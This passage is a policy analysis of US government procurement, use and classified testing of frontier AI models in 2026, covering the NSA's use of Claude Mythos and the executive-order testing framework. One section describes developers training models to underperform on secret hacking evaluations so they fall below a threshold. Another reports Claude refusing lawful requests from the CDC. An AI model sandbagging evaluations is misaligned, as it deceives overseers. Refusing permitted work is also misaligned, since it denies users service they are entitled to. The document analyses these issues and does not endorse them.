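Contractors' criticism of the appeals ruling also applies to the phrase "pattern of conduct". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A "pattern of conduct" could mean repeated late deliveries, which would be an ordinary reason to end a contract, or repeated public objections, which would raise the free-speech problem that Lin identified. Because the annex is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether it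 narrows the phrase or adds exceptions.

Allowing waivers implies that agencies may sometimes need a supplier that will not accept the terms. The Pentagon's own move away from Claude suggests that a year is long enough to replace most software. The one-year limit also puts pressure on the supplier, which must expect to argue over the terms again the following year.

### Civilian contracts

The ban on Anthropic reached civilian agencies faster than the clause did. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches. The GSA suspended the models on the day of Trump's post. Within about a week the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs had also cut off access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude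 and told its staff that using the model was "strictly prohibited". These agencies were following the president's order, and none had reported a security problem of its own. Lin's judgment later removed the order's legal basis.

In March 2026 the GSA proposed a version of the clause for civilian procurement, publishing draft contract terms that would require AI suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. The draft is not binding, but its wording is so close to Hegseth's that coincidence is unlikely.

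Such a clause would have different consequences in civilian agencies, which decide who receives benefits, whom to audit and whom to deport. Most of the people affected are in the United States. A developer's ban on using its model for such decisions might be the only AI-specific rule that governs those decisions. The government's argument about wartime command is weak here, because a benefits office can usually wait a day for its supplier to answer.

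Civilian agencies have a legitimate complaint about models that refuse reasonable requests, but the clause would not necessarily solve it, because permission in a contract does not stop a model from refusing. Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention even though the agency already had a lawful purpose.

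## The NSA's use of Claude Mythos to find software flaws

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was trying out a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, for finding software flaws. The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under which agencies decide whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying, dates from a time when experts found flaws slowly, by hand.

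### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. In Linux, it combined several to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

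Progress had been quick even before this. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first unknown flaw found by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, the flaws reported numbered in the ones or tens, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives results from outside the company. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in the Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos was the first model to carry out both of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

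In June, more than 100 specialists asked the government to lift restrictions on the Mythos models, writing that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Their request gave them a reason to play down the danger, but many also said they regularly used other models for the same work.

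Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This gave defenders a head start, but a private company chose which defenders got one. The White House soon opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, and officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The programme later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

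### The NSA's access

On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations with access to Mythos. Two anonymous sources said the agency was using it, and one said other parts of the Pentagon were too. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the model had not gone to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose main job is to help civilian agencies, hospitals and utilities defend their computers. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and it is unclear why CISA did not get access. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as doing defensive work, therefore had the model before CISA did.

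In May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved a contract for the NSA's access to the model, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The contract, which was then being finalised, reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data. If the report is accurate, Anthropic obtained a broader limit from the NSA than the limit on mass surveillance that the Pentagon had refused.

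The clause barely restricts the NSA's search for software flaws, because program code contains hardly any personal data. It would matter much more if analysts wanted to use Mythos to read intercepted communications, which include Americans' messages. The wording is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the clause covers data collected by accident or the network records of American soldiers. If the model runs on a classified network, Anthropic also can't check whether the NSA is complying.

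Reports of what the NSA does with the model differ. In June Semafor relayed a report that the agency was using it for hacking. The Decoder wrote that Mythos could be used to break into networks in China or Iran, and that it was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers took part in operations. According to Defense One, officials who spoke to the New York Times in August described a more limited use. They said the NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Evaluating the model this way is different from breaking into those networks, although the NSA could use the results to do so.

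All these accounts rest on anonymous sources. Small Wars Journal called offensive use unconfirmed and saw a tension between Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos and its quiet cooperation with the NSA. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic probably saw no conflict, because its demands to the Pentagon had always been about protecting Americans.

### The order that cut off Mythos 5

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Rudd, the NSA's director. His remark is the closest there is to on-the-record confirmation of the NSA's access, but he seems to have overstated the result. According to a post by the Economist's defence editor, cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, a US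 official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The work was a security exercise in which authorised testers attack their own side's networks. An anonymous official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

The next day Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to keep its two newest models, Mythos 5 and the more limited Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic thought the security concern did not justify the order, but it switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

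Some NSA analysts then learned that they would lose Mythos 5, two people told Defense One anonymously. One of these sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official quoted by the Economist's editor said the NSA's testers had lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing. The order was aimed at foreigners, so the analysts probably lost the model only because they used a service that Anthropic had shut down for everyone, not a copy on the agency's own machines.

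This interruption began when Anthropic obeyed an order from a government department other than the Pentagon. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic would cut off the military over a disagreement about ethics. Defense One reported that by late August the administration had lifted the restrictions and the NSA was again experimenting with versions of Mythos.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and EternalBlue

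The charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (United States Government, 2017) favours disclosing a flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. An agency submits the flaw and recommends disclosing or withholding it. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to state their position (*White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*). An Equities Review Board then ratifies any consensus or takes a vote.

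The board's members come from the Pentagon (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of State, Justice, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. They weigh the needs of defence, intelligence and law enforcement, business, and foreign relations, but software companies are not represented on the board.

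EternalBlue, the NSA tool later used in the WannaCry attack, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told reporters that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. The WannaCry attack in May led English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

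The NSA could reasonably have argued in any one of those years that the intelligence was worth the risk, but it would have been assuming that it could keep the tool secret. Disclosure also has limits, since many organisations still had not installed the patch when WannaCry struck two months after its release.

The White House published the charter that November. Inside Privacy attributes its release to criticism over attacks that had reportedly used withheld flaws. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reports that Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, welcomed the openness but objected that the process relied entirely on executive action. A president can therefore change it without Congress's approval.

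### Flaws that a company's model finds

The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge of newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities". On a plain reading, it doesn't matter who or what discovered them. If NSA staff use Mythos to examine a foreign router's software and it finds a flaw, the agency has to submit that flaw as if an employee had found it.

It is less clear when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. A model can list thousands of suspected flaws overnight, some of them false alarms. The agency could say that it doesn't know of a flaw until someone has confirmed it, and then confirm only the ones that interest its hackers. The board would never review the rest, and the software's makers would not be told about them.

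The charter also lets agreements with private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements, restrict what the government reveals. Flaws withheld on those grounds go to the board's chair instead of through the normal process. For flaws that businesses and researchers find, the charter requires only that agencies "appropriately safeguard" the information. Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, but the company can't apply this to flaws found on a classified network it can't see. The public does not know whether Anthropic's contract with the NSA covers the disclosure of such flaws.

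Widespread access to such models also weakens the case for keeping a flaw. Suppose 50 organisations have a model like Mythos, and each has a 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw within a year. If their searches are independent, the chance that none of them finds it is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but the NSA's secret would probably not last the year. If a defender found the flaw first, the maker would patch it and the NSA would lose its way in. If a foreign service found it first, Americans would be exposed to a danger that their government had known about. By August OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar abilities, according to Defense One.

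### Too many flaws to review

The numbers can be large. On 22 May, Anthropic published these counts of high- and critical-severity flaws from its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

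The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on without checking, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic expected many more patches because the usual 90-day disclosure window had not yet ended. Several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

These flaws did not go through the government's process, but an agency running the same model could produce a similar list. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, according to its first public count. If the board spent fifteen minutes on each of the 1,094 confirmed flaws, it would need 274 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Before that, experts in each agency would have to work out who uses the software, how much harm an attack could do and whether anyone else was likely to find the flaw. They would compete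 for time with the people checking whether the flaws were real.

One solution is for the NSA to report every confirmed flaw in widely used software automatically, and for the board to review only the cases where an agency wants to withhold one. This is consistent with the charter's stated preference for disclosure. The alternative is to decide on whole categories at once, such as all flaws in a certain make of router. That would save time, but a category could include a flaw that also affects hospitals. Neither approach would relieve the maintainers, who would receive even more reports. The NSA would also know about a flaw it could still exploit during the weeks before the maintainers issued a patch.

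### Gold Eagle

The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is meant to help with this second problem. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury leads the clearinghouse in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and companies take part voluntarily. It is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, so that volunteers do not get the same report from several teams. It also confirms flaws, decides which are most urgent and helps to distribute patches.

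The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the order's deadline. Open-source software providers are participating, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports and prioritising patches but did not say how many flaws it had helped to fix, CyberScoop reported. Funding may be a problem, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse for 2027. The report also warned that a central store of sensitive information about security weaknesses would attract attackers.

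The Gold Eagle clearinghouse coordinates repairs once someone has decided to report a flaw. It does not replace the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the order never mentions, and the order does not require the NSA to hand over flaws it wants to keep. A company that reports an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle is also giving it to a body that the NSA helped to set up, and the order has no rule against an intelligence agency using the report before the patch is ready. There is no evidence that this has happened. But joining is voluntary, and a written ban on such use would give companies a better reason to join.

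### An exception to the Pentagon's ban

The NSA kept using Anthropic's technology after its own department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The practical defence is that the agency needed the model. The New York Times reported that Mythos was the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks because newer chips were scarce, although Axios reported that OpenAI was offering agencies a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security. Rival states would also keep looking for flaws while the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over a contract.

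The kind of work also matters. People may die if a model that plans strikes fails or refuses in the middle of an operation, whereas a tester can catch a false report of a software flaw by trying to reproduce the flaw. A dishonest supplier could still train its model to overlook certain flaws, but the NSA can check the same code with a second model. It therefore makes sense to trust Anthropic for this task and not for others.

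That argument would support a rule that applied to everyone. Instead the president's chief of staff personally approved an NSA exemption that Small Wars Journal called "legally murky". The Pentagon's contractors had to stop using Claude in their defence work, even for tasks that were just as easy to check, such as reviewing code. The rule-of-law objection is that the government enforced a finding of danger against private companies but set it aside, without publishing its reasons, for an agency that found it inconvenient. Officials can also withdraw such an exemption as informally as they granted it, which gives them power over the supplier.

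The government can fairly defend withholding its reasons, since publishing them might have revealed which networks the NSA was testing and what equipment it lacked. But officials could have published the criteria for an exemption without naming the agency that used it. The waivers in NSPM-11 come closer to this, although part of that memorandum is classified.

According to the Times report, the White House wanted to use the NSA contract as a template for agreements with other companies. If it does, the ban on processing Americans' data could become a standard term, and Anthropic's competitors would gain part of what Anthropic lost. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) offers the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman as an expert on how such contracts, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. The public cannot read the NSA contract. The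 companies whose agreements the Pentagon announced in May had accepted "lawful operational use" instead, and no other supplier is publicly known to have obtained the NSA contract's terms.

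## Government testing of models behind classification

The NSA's test for models that are dangerously good at hacking is secret, as is its contract for Mythos. Some tests of AI models have to be secret. To find out whether a chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester must know which answers are right, and the government classifies those answers. Even the questions can help a weapon-maker by revealing which problems matter. A test of hacking ability poses the same difficulty if it includes unpatched software flaws.

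### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic could not on its own judge what Claude knew about nuclear weapons, so it went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for them. By Anthropic's account, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous information out of it. They then gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

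The NNSA's most realistic test material was classified and Anthropic's consisted of its users' private conversations, so neither could show it to the other. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

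In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were right. The three figures also reveal what the test set looked like. If *h* is the share of harmful prompts, the only errors were the 5.2 percent of them that the classifier missed, so

1 − 0.052 × *h* = 0.962

and *h* is about 0.73. Out of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent could still get through 80 harmless prompts without a mistake by luck.

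A low false-alarm rate matters because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 10 in every 100,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean the classifier flagged about 1,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. When Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised these as talk about current events. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

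Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a model knows only what was in its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a good objection to any claim that the classifier stops Claude from leaking secrets, but a weaker one to the worry that a model could assemble scattered public facts into something useful or correct a builder's mistakes. The NNSA's year of red teaming presumably showed how well Claude could do that, but the results are secret. Outsiders can therefore debate the classifier's error rate without knowing how serious the danger was.

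### CAISI's agreements and the DeepSeek evaluations

The government's civilian testers work at CAISI. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. That month it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

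Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because when a model refuses a dangerous task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done it. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. So part of CAISI's testing was already secret before the executive order of June 2026. CAISI published little about the American companies' unreleased models, but it published detailed evaluations of Chinese models.

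The first of these evaluations, in September 2025, covered several DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The second, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, was published in May 2026 and explains its method in enough detail for others to challenge it. CAISI chose nine benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

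To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a technique from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI published, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Claude should solve about three in four tasks of a difficulty that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

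In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched Opus 4.6, then about two months old. CAISI judged V4 closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | CAISI's selection from a university's platform | 46% | 32%, estimated from a sample |
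| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Written by CAISI and unpublished | 60% | 44% |

The largest gap is on the test that DeepSeek could not have seen. A developer may tune its model to well-known tests, or the answers may end up in the training data. But the hacking puzzles came from an existing platform, and the gap there is nearly as large. DeepSeek's model may instead be worse at long, multi-step tasks, which both tests involve. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, but its report is still useful because anyone, including DeepSeek, can see what CAISI did and dispute it.

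### A model's route through Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its new agreements. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a different kind of testing. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

A company that has almost finished a closed model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws can voluntarily ask the government, under section 3(b)(i), whether the model qualifies as a covered frontier model. In August officials encouraged companies to bring models that were as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Testing a model late shows more accurately how the finished product will behave, but it leaves the company less time to fix any problems the testers find.

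Under Section 3(a), the three agencies benchmark the model's hacking ability through a classified process, which also sets the threshold. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might receive a full report, only a verdict, or nothing.

The NSA director then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but he does not need their agreement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out to clients that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. A company cannot opt out of this step, but Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote that handing over access "is the part you opt into" (quoted in Breaking Defense). In practice a company can delay designation by keeping a closed model to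 itself, because the NSA then cannot test it. Once the model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer.

The order attaches no penalty to designation, which can even help a model's sales. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered frontier models for defence, where appropriate.

If the company agrees, section 3(b)(ii) gives the government access for up to 30 days. The period ends when the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. If the order had applied in April, the government could have had Mythos Preview a month before Apple and Microsoft did. The order requires rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use but leaves their content to the framework. Axios's sources said the framework limits which employees can access the model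 and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it.

Under section 3(b)(iii), the company and the government jointly choose the trusted partners that get the model early, but the order gives no criteria for the choice. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

| Step | Can the developer refuse? | What is secret | Appeal |
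|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the model qualifies | Yes | The framework's terms | None needed |
| Benchmark | Only by withholding an unreleased model | Tasks, scores and threshold | None |
| Designation | No | The decision, unless officials share it | None |
| Access for up to 30 days | Yes | Rules on storage and use | None needed |
| Choice of trusted partners | Yes | Criteria | None for a company left out |

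Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later to make Anthropic withhold Mythos 5 from foreigners. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court. A company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have to sue under some other law, as Anthropic did over the supply-chain designation.

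### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August, three days after the deadline. Attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government did not plan to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

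The reasons for keeping a benchmark secret do not justify keeping the framework secret. Small developers need to know who signs a nondisclosure agreement and how long a review lasts so they can plan a release, and these rules would not help a hacker. According to Axios's sources, a covered frontier model must be closed, have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It probably does not apply to many companies with less advanced models, but they cannot read it to check.

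The exclusion of open-weight models is odder. The order does not mention it. On the day officials told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open models to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He argued that traditional regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. But the framework is voluntary, so including open models would not have imposed the kind of regulation he feared.

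The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models, since their developers cannot recall or repair downloaded copies. A better defence of excluding them is that it changes little, because Chinese developers would not submit their models anyway. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models are about eight months behind the American ones. If that gap holds, an ability that the NSA finds in a closed American model this winter could be available for anyone to download by the autumn. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include open-weight models later.

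Other rules govern the tests that agencies use to choose models for themselves. NSPM-11 orders standard test methods. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the intelligence community's chief AI officer sets testing standards for publicly available models on classified networks under the annual defence act. An agency that fails to test its own tools properly mostly harms its own work, at least at first. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409, by contrast, affects companies that may never sell to the government.

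### CAISI after June

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, in which the centre had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

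The centre also published evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, and a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NIST's list of its work. In November it added a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model. Public comments on the draft are due by February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

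Yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House may be deciding case by case what to release, and allowing general guidance and unfavourable findings about Chinese models, though this is a guess from the titles on the list. If so, American customers get independent results mainly about models that few of them use.

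The centre has also lost some of its independence. Its staff now report to the White House, according to ABC News, and it has no permanent leader, although Chris Fall became its director only in the spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

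Officially, the centre's job has hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. A developer with a powerful new model can therefore approach at least two parts of government, only one of which involves the NSA director.

### "Rejected or pulled back"

The president has since put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force". In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the journalist VandeHei (2026) infers that the NSA's hidden part in AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice, since Clayton oversees the agency. The task force's powers over testing are not public.

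VandeHei's article of 6 December makes the more serious claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them. "The administration has rejected or pulled back several models," he wrote, and he compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He named no source for this and did not identify the models.

The sentence could describe several things. If officials told a company that it could not release a model, they would have needed to rely on another law, because section 3(c) says the order does not authorise this. If they asked and the company agreed, the scheme was still voluntary, although a request from an agency that is also a customer is hard to refuse. VandeHei may also have meant known events, such as the Mythos 5 shutdown or the White House's objection to wider access to Mythos Preview. No one has reported that either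 resulted from the NSA's benchmark.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA said on 8 December that it was not slowing AI. The agency was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause some research on encryption. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had made that request. This general denial doesn't settle whether officials turned down particular models. No public document shows that any company has submitted a model under the framework, or that the NSA director has designated one.

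### Accuracy, gaming and mistakes

Secrecy can make a test more accurate. The NSA can build tasks from real military networks and unpatched flaws it knows about, and a model's success on these is better evidence of danger than success on puzzles. If the tasks stay secret, developers can't train models on them.

Companies game commercial benchmarks to raise their scores, but a company gaming a classified test would probably want a lower one. To avoid the NSA's attention, it would aim to score just below the threshold, and if it knew the tasks, it could train its model to fail them while leaving the model's other abilities intact. This is a good reason to hide the tasks, but a much weaker reason to hide how the testers run them.

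How they run them can decide the result. CAISI noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the supporting software and the amount of text the model may produce. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that a model breaks into a test system on one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

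1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

so the same model scores 10 percent under one rule and 88 percent under the other. Either rule may be reasonable, since some attackers get only one chance and others can try all night. But a threshold means little unless the people it affects know which rule applies.

Because CAISI published its set-up, outsiders can work out why its numbers differ from theirs. A developer may not even learn that the NSA's test results differ from its own. The NSA's staff are skilled enough to catch many mistakes themselves, but they are busy and have less reason to look for errors that harm only the developer. Outsiders who judged the NSA's advice on DES and Dual_EC_DRBG could at least study the finished standard, whereas classified model testing produces no standard for them to study.

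### What secrecy does to public trust

Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and the classified systems shows what can happen when the public hears of a secret test second-hand. About a week after the Economist printed the remark, it spread across social media as a claim that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA, according to Tom's Hardware, and the Economist article's author had to correct it publicly. Mythos had also been working with other tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the model itself. Officials could have prevented most of the confusion by publishing a short summary of the number of systems, the time allowed and the testers' initial access, while leaving out the names of the networks and the flaws.

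An official statement that a certain model had passed the hacking threshold would draw criminals' attention to it and show foreign spies which company to steal from. But it would be hard to argue that the government's confirmation added much to the danger, because developers already publicize such abilities. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do on the day it revealed the model, before the NSA had a benchmark.

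### When the tester is also a user

Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted access to every model and was "going to take advantage of that", Defense One reported. The agency that decides which models are dangerous is therefore also looking for models to use. The NSA may get a new model a month before the first private defenders do, and could spend that month searching foreign software for flaws with a tool that nobody else outside the developer has.

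The order calls for rules on use, which may forbid this. If they do, the access logs that Axios described would help enforce them, provided someone outside the NSA reads the logs. The public cannot check any of this. The conflict could also affect the choice of trusted partners. An agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret would benefit if the companies most likely to find the same flaw got the model later, though there is no evidence that the NSA has acted this way.

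One argument for giving the job to the NSA anyway is that people who break into networks for a living know best which abilities matter, and a test written by people without that experience might miss them. The agency also protects military networks, so it has a strong reason to want accurate results. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to do this work. That is doubtful, because CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and its public test of hacking ability used 285 difficult puzzles.

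The NSA's expertise is a reason for it to write the tasks, but not for its director to also set the threshold, apply it and help choose who gets the model next. CISA or CAISI could run the test with tasks from the NSA, and the NSA could buy models for its own operations. The President's Review Group wanted to separate the NSA's attackers and defenders for much the same reason. The weakness of using CAISI is that it now reports to the White House, so it would not be much more independent than a tester that reports to the Pentagon.

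### Published methods and secret questions

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and take no money from the developers they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

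The second proposal is easy to support, because the criteria would reveal nothing about the test. The first would catch technical errors, but Liu admits it would take extra time, which matters when the whole review lasts 30 days. It would do less about the conflict of interest, because these centres depend on contracts with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, and may hesitate to tell the agency that its benchmark is wrong.

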